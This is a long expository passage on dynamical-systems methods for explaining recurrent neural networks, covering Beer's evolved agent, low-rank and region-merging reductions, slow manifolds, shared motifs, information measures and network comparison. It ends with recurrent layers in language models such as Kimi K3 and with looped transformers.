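One remedy is to look for the direction in which left and right turns differ most. In this network that direction is the switch, but the method can also pick out a neuron that has no effect on steering. If we add a neuron that receives a connection of weight 20 from the switch and has no outgoing connections, its state differs by 17.2 between left and right turns, compared with 5.2 for the switch, yet perturbing it does not change the steering. Distinguishing a neuron that controls steering from one that only follows the switch requires perturbing it in the full network.

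### Sixteen variables in two drawings

Beer's 2003 paper *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* shows how much a well-chosen drawing can explain. The agent moves left and right while an object falls towards it, and it evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its CTRNN has 14 neurons: seven for the sensors, five interneurons between sensors and motors, and two for the motors. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the complete system, which has two more variables, the agent's horizontal position x and the object's height h:

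dx/dt = 5[σ(y₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(y₁₄ + θ₁₄)]

dh/dt = −3

The agent scans each object by moving from side to side several times before settling under it or moving away. This scanning evolved unexpectedly, and nobody could infer it directly from the equations.

To explain the scanning, Beer separated how the object's relative position affects the agent's movement from how that movement changes the relative position. For each relative position, he held the sensor readings constant and found the horizontal velocity at which the agent would settle. He coloured the position blue if that velocity was towards the object, red if it was away from it, and green if it could be either. He made one map for circles and one for diamonds, then drew the agent's actual paths over them, coloured by the agent's velocity at each moment.

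The maps and paths together explain scanning as a series of reversals and overshoots. When an agent moving towards the object enters a red region, it reverses if it stays there long enough for its velocity to approach the settled value. If it leaves sooner, it overshoots. The same applies to an agent moving away that enters a blue region. The maps consist of frozen-input portraits, each reduced to a velocity. The paths are also needed because an overshoot happens when the input changes before the network has settled, which those portraits don't show.

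Beer also traced the map for circles back to individual neurons. He drew a separate map for each of four interneurons, and the sum of these maps closely resembled the full one. The fifth interneuron appeared to play no significant part. Zednik reports that changing the size of particular regions changed the behaviour predictably. A smaller central region made the agent avoid objects more often, whether or not it should, while a larger one made it catch more.

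Such a map would still have two axes if the network had a thousand neurons, because the axes describe the agent's surroundings. The neurons affect only the colours. The green area may grow with the network. In that area, the object's position alone does not determine which way the agent will go, because the agent's earlier states also matter.

### Choosing the axes

Another of Beer's drawings plots the height of the object, its horizontal distance from the agent and the output of interneuron 9. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary published with Beer's paper, the philosopher Andy Clark says the method allows projections onto any combination of variables that the theorist suspects will help to explain or predict. The choice of variables therefore depends on the theorist's judgement.

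Two of the three axes are easy to justify from the task. For a given shape, the relative position of object and agent determines every sensor reading, and because objects fall at a constant speed, their height also indicates how much time has passed. The third axis can be any of the 14 neurons, and a person can look at 14 drawings in a few minutes. With 100 neurons and the same two position variables, there are 171,700 ways to choose three of the 102 variables as axes, not counting axes that mix neurons.

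A computer could search these combinations by scoring each on how early it predicts whether the agent will catch the object, or on how well the plotted variables predict their own next values. If the second score is perfect, the plotted variables' current values determine their next ones, and the projection can serve as a working model of the network. Perturbing the network's state along the best axes would then test whether they affect the outcome or only reflect it.

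Someone would still need to define the outcome for this search. In *Mind/body problems?*, De Pinedo and Noble think that a reader who had only Beer's dynamical description, and had never been told what the agent does, would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to see that all this complexity serves to catch circles and avoid diamonds. If a program scores projections by how well they predict a catch, its programmer has already supplied the most useful part of the description, which is what the agent does.

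The search may also fail because no small set of axes is enough. If the outcome depended on ten independent switches, any three axes would leave out most of what determines it. If steering instead depended on the average of fifty weakly varying neurons, one axis combining them would show it clearly, although no single neuron would. Researchers studying language models look for such combined directions, which they call features.

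### Would representations make it scale?

Beer explained his agent without finding any representations, which in this debate are inner states that stand for something, such as a circle or a goal. The cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman stated his objection to Beer's approach in the title of his commentary, *But Will It Scale Up? Not Without Representations*.

The objection could be about what such agents can do or what researchers can explain. An agent without representations may be unable to plan or to recognise thousands of objects, but that would limit what evolution can build without representations rather than what dynamical analysis can explain. The claim that dynamical analysis will not scale requires both that more capable agents rely on representations and that an analysis of trajectories and attractors would miss those representations.

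The second premise is doubtful. Sussillo and Barak used dynamical analysis to find eight attractors in their three-bit memory network, one for each combination of bits, although the network was about seventy times the size of Beer's. These attractors are representations in a modest sense, and they made the analysis easier because three remembered bits describe the network's lasting state far more briefly than 1,000 numbers do. Edelman may therefore be right that representations help with scaling, but they can be part of a dynamical explanation.

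Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, asks how representations would show up in an analysis like Beer's. Beer found none in an evolved agent, which is informative if the method can detect representations but proves nothing if it would miss them even in a traditional AI program that manipulates symbols. Beer expected representations to correspond fairly directly to objects and relations in our description of the agent's world. Bullock replies that they might correspond in a complicated way to things that matter to the agent but are missing from our description.

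The three-bit network meets part of this challenge by showing that the method can find representations when they exist. But Sussillo and Barak had set the task and knew which bits to look for. A test that depends less on knowing what to look for is to measure how much the neurons' states reveal about an object beyond what the current sensor readings reveal. Zednik mentions that Ward and Ward had already looked for representations in Beer's own agent by 2009. Even a positive result would need a follow-up, because the bystander neuron in the walking robot also carries information about the turn.

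Clark raises a different concern about Beer's three-dimensional drawing, which treats the environment, the body and the neurons alike, as variables in one system. Clark imagines a child who plays the same catching game on a screen, makes a wrong move and immediately knows it is wrong, but cannot correct it. A description that treats every influence on the movement alike may hide the difference between what the child knows and what the child's hand does.

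Clark accepts that a state outside the brain can also play the special role, as when a person keeps a number in mind by holding up fingers. The example does not count against Beer's explanation of this agent, which uses the same neurons for judging and acting, but it does limit what can be concluded from that explanation. Beer took a decision to be an irreversible commitment, and so concluded that the agent decides only shortly before it acts. Clark objects that people make firm decisions and later change them, so the same criterion would miss many human decisions.

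A drawing of the child's movements could include the child's judgement if someone found the neural states that carry it and gave them an axis. Clark's concern is then a practical question of which variables to plot. The choice matters for the walking robot, because the state that determines the turn accounts for 1.5% of the variance.

In his original paper, Beer wrote that the network does not really distinguish circles from diamonds on its own, and that the distinction arises over time as network, body and environment interact. The title of his reply to the commentaries, *Arches and stones in cognitive architecture*, fits this position, because no single stone holds up an arch. He could support the position for a 14-neuron agent by showing the interaction in detail. It doesn't follow that larger networks will also lack parts with identifiable roles, and the three-bit network has some.

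### Eliasmith's dilemma

Eliasmith (1996), in *The third contender*, argued that dynamical models of the mind fail whether they have few variables or many. If a model has few variables, each must summarise many processes. Such a collective variable may reproduce the overall behaviour, but nobody can say what it corresponds to or trace the behaviour back to its source. A model with a variable for each connection in a human brain would produce a trajectory through perhaps a trillion dimensions. Eliasmith argues that nobody could interpret that trajectory, even with unlimited computing power and perfect measurements of the starting state.

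The objection to using few variables is strongest against the models Eliasmith discussed, in which psychologists guessed at equations for human behaviour and adjusted the parameters until the output looked right. Researchers who study an evolved network, by contrast, have its full equations as well as the low-dimensional summary, so they can define a collective variable by a formula, such as the difference between two motor outputs, and calculate how each neuron contributes to it. Beer did this with his maps for individual interneurons.

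A large number of dimensions does not by itself make a trajectory impossible to interpret, because a long list of numbers can have a short explanation, as the 59,049 fixed points of ten unconnected neurons do. Eliasmith's objection applies to networks for which nobody has found a shorter description, but he does not show that none exists. Zednik leaves open how far Beer's methods will extend to larger and more realistic systems.

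### Understanding without a picture

Zednik argues that Beer's account explains the agent because it identifies working parts and shows how changing them would change the behaviour. Both can be done without a drawing. The rule for reversals and overshoots can be stated in a sentence, and a computer can test it by changing the velocities at chosen positions and running the agent again. Sussillo and Barak likewise used pulses to test the role of the saddles in all 1,000 dimensions, without a projection. In the walking robot, a reader can predict the effect of every push on the steering from the statement that neuron 100 is a switch with a threshold at 3.00, but cannot predict any of these effects from the drawing that captures the most variance.

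Researchers may still be able to explain a network that nobody can draw, but they lose the chance to notice something in a drawing that they had not decided to look for. A person can spot an unexpected loop or gap, whereas a program that scores projections finds only what its score rewards. Researchers who work with larger networks therefore have to think of more of the possible mechanisms before they can test for them.

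## Smaller descriptions that can stand in for the full network

Suppose 100 neurons each have a bias of −3 and send a connection of weight 0.06 to every neuron, including themselves. They all receive the same total input, so any differences between their states fade within a few time constants. Their shared state then follows dy/dt = −y + 6σ(y − 3), the equation of the bistable neuron from earlier sections. The network has three fixed points, whereas 100 copies of that neuron with no connections between them have 3¹⁰⁰. This single equation can replace the original hundred except during the short period when the neurons' states still differ.

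Most networks do not reduce so neatly. Researchers have proposed several kinds of reduced description for them. Each leaves something out, so anyone who uses one needs a way to tell when the missing part mattered.

### Low-rank networks

The 100 neurons reduce to one equation because their weight matrix has rank one. A matrix W has rank R if R is the smallest number of columns with which one can write it as W = UVᵀ, where U and V each have n rows. Here U is a column of ones and V a column of 0.06s. For a CTRNN whose time constants all equal one, with inputs I(t) arriving through fixed input weights B, the equation becomes

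dy/dt = −y + U Vᵀσ(y + θ) + B I(t)

The product Vᵀσ(y + θ) is a list of R numbers. Multiplying it by U gives a combination of the R columns of U, so the recurrent connections can push the state only along those R directions. The inputs can push it only along the columns of B, one for each input channel. Nothing but the leak acts on the rest of the state, which falls below 1% of its initial size within five time constants. The lasting activity of a thousand neurons therefore needs at most R dimensions plus one for each input channel. Without input, one can write y = Uz and obtain R equations for the R numbers in z:

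dz/dt = −z + Vᵀσ(Uz + θ)

This reduction uses the network's connections, not the variance of its activity, so it can succeed where principal component analysis fails. In the walking robot of the previous section, the only recurrent connection runs from the steering switch to itself. The recurrent weight matrix therefore has rank one, and its single direction corresponds to the switch, which the plot of the first two principal components left out.

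The derivation assumes equal time constants, but evolution usually varies them. If the neurons have K different time constants, each group that shares one can need up to R dimensions, or KR in total. When every neuron has a different time constant, KR is at least the number of neurons, so this limit does not guarantee a smaller description. The fixed points still lie in the R-dimensional space, because time constants do not affect where the velocity is zero.

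Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, used the reduction to find every fixed point of large piecewise-linear networks. In a space of R dimensions, the flat boundaries of n ReLU units create at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,R)

regions, where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of n. To check a region for a fixed point, one solves R linear equations. A network of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, but if its rank is 2, at most 500,501 of them can occur.

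| Rank | Most regions for 1,000 units | Time at a million regions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | A thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 500,501 | Half a second |
| 3 | 166,667,501 | Under three minutes |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | About three months |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10²³ | About 8 billion years |

For a fixed rank R, the computation needed for the full search grows no faster than nᴿ, which is polynomial in the number of units n. But the rank is in the exponent, and Pals and colleagues concede that the search may take too much computation even at a moderate rank.

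Within its range, the search is guaranteed to find every fixed point, unlike SCYFI. Pals and colleagues tried both on a rank-2 network trained to hold one of eight angles. Their search found all 17 fixed points, while SCYFI generally missed some when allowed the same number of matrix inversions. They add that SCYFI can be faster for some networks, since its speed depends on the dynamics.

An evolved weight matrix almost never has exactly low rank, because independent mutations to the weights make the matrix full-rank, but this can be harmless. If we add an independent random number to each weight of the 100 identical neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the size of the original weights, the rank rises from 1 to 100. The network typically still has one low and one high resting state, because the random contributions to each neuron largely cancel while those from the original, equal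 weights add up.

In other networks, dropping a small part of the weights removes a behaviour. One example is a network of ten switch-like neurons with no connections between them. Nine have a self-weight of 6 and a bias of −3, and the tenth has a self-weight of 5 and a bias of −2.5. The best rank-9 approximation of the weight matrix keeps 93% of the total squared weight but deletes the tenth neuron's self-weight, which halves the number of attractors from 1,024 to 512. The share of the weights dropped is therefore a poor guide to the damage. A better test is to start the full and reduced networks from the same states, disturb both in the same way and check whether they settle into the same states.

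A low-rank network can also be fitted to recorded activity without knowing the weights. Pals and colleagues fitted a rank-3 network with built-in noise to one minute of brain waves from 64 electrodes, and it matched the accuracy of an earlier noise-free model that needed 16 dimensions. They suspect that fewer dimensions suffice because the model replaces complicated deterministic chaos with simple dynamics plus chance. That may be right for a brain, but a simulated controller without noise is deterministic. Any of its motion that a small model treats as noise comes from mechanism the model lacks, so the size of the fitted noise indicates how much is missing.

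### Merging linear regions

A piecewise-linear network can also have a short description if its trajectories visit only a few of its regions. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, start from an accurate model with more regions than it needs and merge them. Their networks follow the same kind of rule as those that SCYFI searches, but only some of the units are ReLUs and the others are linear. The procedure has five steps:

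1. Train a parent network, with ten ReLU units in most of their experiments, to reproduce the behaviour of interest.
2. Run it, record which regions it visits and calculate which of them contain a fixed point.
3. Replace one ReLU with a linear unit. This removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. Reject the replacement if it would merge two regions that contain different fixed points.
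4. Repeat this for every permitted sequence of replacements, which gives a tree of coarser and coarser candidates.
5. Retrain the chosen candidates with the parent's trajectories as a guide, turning the selected ReLUs into linear units gradually.

The rule in the third step follows from a lower bound. A linear region contains at most one fixed point if the inverse in SCYFI's equation exists. A model that reproduces Q isolated fixed points, each in the interior of a region it visits, therefore needs at least Q regions. It also needs at least log₂Q ReLU units, since P units have only 2ᴾ patterns. A model that reproduces all Q fixed points with exactly Q regions has the fewest regions possible for a model of this kind.

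The bound isn't always reachable. For the Dadras system, a chaotic system with three variables and five fixed points, the example that Tamura and Tanaka show needed a sixth region with no fixed point in it. They also tested three chaotic Chua systems, whose trajectories circle several centres in turn, and memory tasks like the one that Sussillo and Barak used. The percentages below show how often each method produced a minimal model, from 30 random starts per task:

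| Task | Reference fixed points | Small network trained directly | Small network reduced from a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 27 | 29% | 78% |

A small model may exist even though direct training rarely finds it, so failing to train one is weak evidence that the dynamics are complicated.

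A model with the right number of regions can still have its fixed points in the wrong places. The reduced models recovered the positions of about 99% of the fixed points for three scrolls and 81% for five, but only 22% for the Dadras system. Some of the Dadras points were already misplaced in the parent models, and the reduction preserves the parent's fixed points.

In the memory tasks, the minimal models recovered every stable state but only 55% of the expected saddles for two bits and 41% for three bits. The missing saddles are only weak evidence against the models, because the expected positions assume that the network stores each bit independently. Three independent bits would give twelve saddles with one unstable direction, but Sussillo and Barak found sixteen in a network that did the task.

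Building the tree took a median of 0.2 seconds for a parent with 10 ReLUs and 10.2 seconds for one with 14. If the time kept growing at that rate, building it for a parent with 30 would take about two years.

Counting regions also works better for some networks than for others. Ten unconnected switches can be described completely as "ten copies of one switch", but they have 59,049 fixed points, so a piecewise-linear model of them needs at least that many regions. Because an evolved CTRNN has smooth units, the method can only produce a separate model trained to imitate it. That model shows one mechanism that is sufficient for the behaviour, but a researcher has to look for the predicted fixed points and thresholds in the controller itself to find out whether it uses the same mechanism.

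### Slow rings in place of fixed points

Some tasks require a network to remember a quantity that can take any value, such as a heading. The textbook mechanism is a continuous attractor, a line, ring or surface that consists entirely of fixed points and attracts the states around it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

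dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(1 − x₂, 0)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(1 − x₁, 0)

While both units are active, the difference x₁ − x₂ stays constant and the sum x₁ + x₂ returns to 1. Every point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore a fixed point, and the pair can store any difference between −1 and 1.

Even a tiny change in the weights destroys this. If the inhibitory weights change from −1 to −1.001, the difference grows by 0.1% per time constant, and only three fixed points remain: a stable one at each end of the line and a saddle in the middle. If they change to −0.999, the difference shrinks and only the middle point remains, now stable. The three phase portraits are qualitatively different, yet over ten time constants a stored value changes by at most about 1% in each.

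Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Fenichel. If states approach the continuous attractor quickly from all sides, a small enough change to the equations leaves a set of the same shape close by. This set, called a slow manifold, still attracts nearby states, but the state now drifts slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues also showed that the error of a stored value after time t, averaged over the manifold, is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. They proved that a change to the equations no larger than this speed can turn the manifold back into a continuous attractor, so the speed shows how far a network is from the ideal.

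This description keeps the shape of the manifold and the speed along it, and discards the number and positions of the fixed points, which often vary for reasons that have little to do with the task. In a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, random changes to the weights left 2 to 12 fixed points, always on a ring. Ságodi and colleagues then trained networks of 64, 128 and 256 units to remember an angle or to track one from its rate of change. Most had a ring of alternating stable points and saddles, in varying numbers, while a few had slow limit cycles. For both kinds, the error stayed below the limit within the 256 time steps of training.

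To find the ring, one simulates the network, keeps the slow parts of the trajectories and fits a closed curve through them, which requires no search for fixed points. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) applies the same measure to networks in which the units' combined activity scales down each unit's response, and reports top speeds of roughly 0.001 to 0.0001 on the manifold.

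The discarded details matter when the memory has to last longer. On a ring with k evenly spaced stable points, a remembered angle eventually drifts to one of them, which can be up to 180/k degrees away (45° for four points, 15° for twelve). On a limit cycle, the network eventually loses the angle altogether. The same network may therefore need a different description if a robot has to hold its heading for an hour rather than a second.

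The method applies when one eigenvalue along the ring is close to zero and the rest are clearly negative, so that the state returns to the ring much faster than it moves along it. Without this gap, the fitted curve may consist of states that the network merely passes through slowly. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to their networks during training, which favours strong attraction to the ring. Networks that evolved without noise may lack this gap, so each one has to be checked.

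### Parts that several tasks share

In Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo's *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), networks trained on 15 tasks reused sets of fixed points across tasks, so they did not need a separate set for each one. Some tasks required the network to report the direction of a stimulus after a delay, others to report the opposite direction, and others to report whether two stimuli belonged to the same category. One set of inputs specified the task. Apart from noise, every input stayed constant during each phase of a trial, such as stimulus, memory or response, so each phase had an ordinary phase portrait. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation, such as a ring that stores an angle.

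To see whether two phases or two tasks share a motif, they blend the inputs:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

Driscoll and colleagues raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and find the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly and keep their stability, the motif is shared. In a 256-unit network trained on a single memory task, the ring that stored the angle persisted from the memory phase to the response phase, and only rotated from directions that don't affect the output to directions that do. Two category tasks shared an unstable fixed point that pushed the state away from the boundary between the categories. But when they blended a delayed response in the opposite direction with an immediate response in the same direction, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place and its stability changed, which showed that a bifurcation separated the two tasks.

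The result depends on the path between the two inputs. In the single neuron with a self-weight of 6, raising the bias from −4 to −1 causes two folds. If we lower the self-weight to 3, raise the bias, and then restore the self-weight, the neuron has one stable state throughout and never bifurcates. For the same reason, Driscoll and colleagues say that another path might have revealed shared fixed points where they found a jump.

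Motifs leave out most of the phase portrait. During the blending, several to hundreds of other fixed points also moved through state space. For the category tasks, Driscoll and colleagues followed only the unstable fixed point nearest to where the trajectory ended. Each comparison takes about 21 searches for fixed points, and 15 tasks make 105 pairs before counting the phases. To choose which pairs to examine, the team first measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in each phase of each task. Phases that used the same groups of units were good candidates for a shared motif.

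Driscoll and colleagues then tested the motifs by silencing groups of units. Silencing a group that was active in delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, and it disturbed the fixed points in the response phase but not in the stimulus phase. If it had impaired unrelated tasks just as much, the proposed division into motifs would have been wrong. This test works when each motif has its own group of units, as in the networks whose units had only non-negative outputs. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs can also be negative, the motifs were spread over combinations of units. CTRNN neurons have positive outputs, but Driscoll and colleagues also penalised high activity during training, which evolutionary algorithms usually don't do.

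### Measurements without a portrait

All these methods describe a network by how its state changes over time. Other methods measure how its neurons relate to one another or to events outside the network, without constructing a phase portrait.

Information theory is the most developed of these. The mutual information between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, describes how Beer and Paul Williams used information theory alongside dynamical analysis. Their agents watched two objects fall one after the other and had to catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. Some of the evolved agents relied heavily on their bodies to make the comparison and others hardly at all. Beer aimed to connect the informational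 and dynamical explanations of the same agent.

Steven Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, applied such measures to whole populations. He used Polyworld, a simulated world in which agents with simple vision look for food, fight and mate. Selection comes only from survival and reproduction, with no fitness score. He measured information storage by how well a neuron's last ten states predict its next one, and information transfer by how much the states of the neurons that send it signals add to that prediction. While the agents were adapting, storage rose faster than in control populations that evolved without selection. Transfer rose briefly and then fell, which he had not expected.

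Ten simulations produced 137,740 agents, far more than anyone could analyse one portrait at a time. However, the measures describe a network without showing what any part of it does. They can also be misleading. In the walking robot, a leg neuron's past predicts its next state very well even though the neuron stores nothing, because an outside rhythm drives it. Williams avoided this problem by feeding the networks random inputs, but such inputs can drive them into states that the agents never reach in life. Calculating the measures also takes a lot of data, and for one of them he used at most 250 connections per agent.

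Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen (2023), in *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They evolved creatures that fight each other, with up to 340 hidden neurons (those between the inputs and outputs) and tens of thousands of connections. To map a network, they held the creature in place and switched a stimulus on for 100 time steps and off for 100, three times. They then used a statistical test to identify the neurons whose activity differed between the two conditions. They grouped neurons that responded to the same stimuli into one module, so a diagram could show a few modules instead of hundreds of neurons. The work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and stimuli.

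In one creature with 113 hidden neurons, 31 responded to opponents and 16 to allies. During fights, the activity of these modules depended on how much of the creature's field of view an opponent's forearm covered. Godin-Dubois and colleagues interpret this as a way of judging distance.

The map can miss neurons that respond only to stimuli the researchers didn't think to test. Many neurons in the creature with 340 neurons remained unassigned even after tests of touch, vision and hearing. The map can also include modules that the behaviour never uses. Another creature had neurons that responded to touch and injury, but nothing hit its main body during its fights. Nor can the map distinguish neurons that contribute to the behaviour from those that don't, like the one in the walking robot. Silencing a module during a fight would show whether the behaviour depends on it.

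### Comparing networks with each other

When evolution produces many controllers for the same task, it helps to know which of them work alike. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two networks without identifying the fixed points of either. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the calculation. For each network, one fits a matrix A that predicts the activity at the next time step from the current activity. The distance between networks X and Y is then

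d(X, Y) = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Trying every C means that it makes no difference which neuron does what. If one single-variable system shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and another to 0.5, their distance is 0.4. Two systems that spiral at the same rate in opposite directions have a distance of zero, since a reflection turns one into the other.

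The comparison keeps the rates at which patterns of activity grow, fade and rotate, and loses whatever the matrix can't reproduce. A linear rule can't have exactly two resting states, so a matrix fitted to the bistable neuron's current state alone misses the memory. Ostrow and colleagues reduce this problem by also including recent states. Predicting activity the matrix wasn't fitted to tests the fit, and if the predictions are poor, the distances mean little.

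Restricting C to rotations and reflections can also make equivalent networks look different, for example when one has the same dynamics as the other but in stretched coordinates. *Beyond DSA* (2026) instead bases the comparison on conjugacy, under which two systems are equivalent if an invertible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other.

Measuring the distances between networks can reduce the number that need explaining, although the distances do not explain the networks themselves. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* used the distances to draw a map of trained networks, only some of which had learned to represent numbers by the timing of oscillations. A researcher with a hundred evolved controllers could map them the same way and then analyse one from each cluster.

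### Does the simplicity come from the task?

Most of the networks simplified by these methods were trained by gradient descent on tasks that were easy to describe. A network that has to remember an angle needs something like a ring, and one that has to remember three bits needs eight stable responses, whether it has 64 units or 1,000. The descriptions may be small because the tasks are small. The inputs in these experiments also make the networks easier to analyze. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, fixed-point analysis can explain the 15-task networks because their inputs are constant within each phase. A robot's sensor readings, by contrast, change as it moves.

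The objection is about tasks, and size alone seems to matter less. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, although the researchers had expected the extra capacity to change the solution.

Recordings from animals suggest that more varied behaviour may need a larger description. Pals and colleagues fitted a rank-4 network to recordings from the hippocampus of rats running along a track, and a rank-12 network to a longer recording that included periods of rest. But they chose these ranks themselves, so the fits don't show that the longer recording needed all twelve dimensions.

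Evolved networks may be less tidy than trained ones. Driscoll and colleagues penalised large weights and high activity, which discourages anything superfluous. An evolutionary algorithm with no such penalty keeps a mutation that adds useless activity as long as it doesn't lower the score. This activity would make an evolved network look more complicated than its mechanism is, but it is only a minor problem if someone can identify and remove it, as Husbands and colleagues did with the idle neurons in their robots.

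The evidence on evolved networks is indirect. Williams measured how a tiny difference between two copies of a Polyworld network changes over time without input. In a typical network that had evolved under selection, the difference shrank by more than half at each time step, so less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten steps. Diagrams of individual networks from early in a simulation generally showed a single stable fixed point, even when he made the connections much stronger than they had been during the simulation. Later networks could oscillate or become chaotic, mostly when he strengthened their connections.

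These results show that evolution can produce orderly networks, but they also support the objection. Williams concluded that agents could survive in this world with little memory, mostly by reacting to what they saw. When he made the environment harder, the networks moved closer to the border between order and chaos.

These measurements also don't show how many dimensions the activity occupies while an agent is behaving. A network that settles to one point without input can still respond to varied input with activity in as many dimensions as it has neurons, and the activity in Fadera's simulations nearly did this. Researchers could test this directly by evolving controllers of the same size for one, five and twenty tasks, and finding the smallest reduced model that predicts how each controller responds to a perturbation. If that model grew with the number of tasks, but not with the number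 of neurons when the task stayed the same, the simplicity would come from the task.

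## Recurrent and looped language models

Language models handle a far wider range of tasks than any network in the earlier sections, and some of the largest now have a recurrent state. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, whose attention layers store and look up information about every earlier token. The stored information grows with the text, so these layers have no state space of fixed size. Two other designs are more like the networks discussed so far. One replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent layers that have a state of fixed size. The other, the looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times over the same text before predicting the next token.

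### Recurrent layers in current models

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 93 layers: 69 use a recurrent design named Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and 24 use attention. Moonshot kept the 69 recurrent layers in K3.1 Pro, released in November. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another new model with three KDA layers for each attention layer.

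Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the state of one KDA head in K3 is a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. Even with a single head per layer, the 69 layers would have more than 1.1 million state variables. A CTRNN of that size would be hopeless to map, but these layers follow a much simpler rule:

h_t = A(u_t) h_{t−1} + B(u_t) u_t

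Here h is the state and u_t is the layer's input at token t. The matrices A and B depend on the input but not on the state, so the update is linear in h. State-space layers such as Mamba have the same form. If the input stays constant and every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below one, the state approaches the single fixed point (I − A)⁻¹Bu from any starting point. Changing the constant input moves this point but never creates a second one.

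For KDA, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, give the transition matrix as A = (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α). The key k is a vector of length one that serves as an address, and v is the value to store there. The whole update is

S_t = (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α)S_{t−1} + βkvᵀ

The gates α, which lie between 0 and 1, first shrink the old content. The layer then reads the state's content at address k and moves it a fraction β of the way towards v. Suppose every gate is 0.99, β is 0.5 and the same token keeps arriving. The content at address k settles at 99% of v, while content at addresses perpendicular to k fades by 1% per token, so half of it is gone after 69 tokens.

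### Simple portraits and complicated sequences

Such a layer can't store information by choosing between attractors, as the bistable neuron does. Its update is linear, so if two different sequences of states both follow the update for a given text, the sequence halfway between them does too. This rules out two separate stable responses. If the gates always stay below some value less than one, the layer has exactly one stable response to each text, or an echo index of one, and it stores information by forgetting slowly.

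A gate of exactly one is an exception because the state is then fully retained, as *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) notes. With all gates at one and β between 0 and 1, a repeated token determines the content at its own key but leaves everything orthogonal to that key unchanged, so the frozen-input portrait contains a continuum of fixed points. Older linear-attention layers add kvᵀ at each token without correcting what is already there. Their A is the identity matrix, and a repeated token makes the state grow forever, so there is no fixed point.

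Even when each input's phase portrait is trivial, the order of the inputs can produce behaviour that appears in none of the portraits. Suppose one token turns the state (a, b) into (2b, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2a). Repeating either token brings any state to zero within two steps, and both transitions have only zero eigenvalues. But alternating the tokens turns (a, 0) into (0, 2a) and then (4a, 0), so the state grows fourfold with every pair. Siems and colleagues show that KDA transitions never increase the state's norm, which rules out this kind of growth.

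They still allow a layer to compute through the order of its tokens. If β may reach 2, a token can reflect the state in a mirror line, and repeating that token only flips the state back and forth. Two tokens whose mirror lines are 60° apart rotate the state by 120° when one follows the other. Such a layer can track three objects as pairs of them swap places, although each frozen-input portrait shows only flipping. Siems and colleagues allowed the gates to take negative values, so a single token can also rotate the state. They proved that one such layer can track any reordering of three or four objects. One layer cannot do this for five objects if its transitions never lengthen the state and it uses only finitely many states.

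The linear update also makes it possible to explain the state exactly for any particular text. The state is a sum with one term for each earlier token. Each term is what the network wrote to the state at that token, multiplied by the transition matrices of all the tokens since. Calculating this sum doesn't require a search for fixed points. It doesn't explain how the network computes the keys, values and gates, however, because these depend nonlinearly on the layers below.

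*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in models combining linear and attention layers, the linear layers help build the query, which determines what to look up, and the attention layers do the lookup. In larger models, several blocks build the query together. *DASC* (2026) uses the structure of the gates, without running any text, to estimate how long different parts of the recurrent state retain information. It ranks the parts using these estimates, which is a less detailed aim than explaining what they store.

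The guarantee of a single response also holds only when the input text is fixed. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, much as a robot's movements change what its sensors receive. This closed loop is nonlinear and may have several long-run outcomes. It also includes the attention layers, whose store of earlier tokens keeps growing, so the whole model still has no fixed number of dimensions.

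### Looped transformers that settle into a cycle

A looped transformer applies the same map repeatedly. For a given text, its state consists of one vector per token, and each pass through the block updates these vectors. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) distinguishes models trained with loops from the start, such as Huginn and Ouro, from ordinary models converted later.

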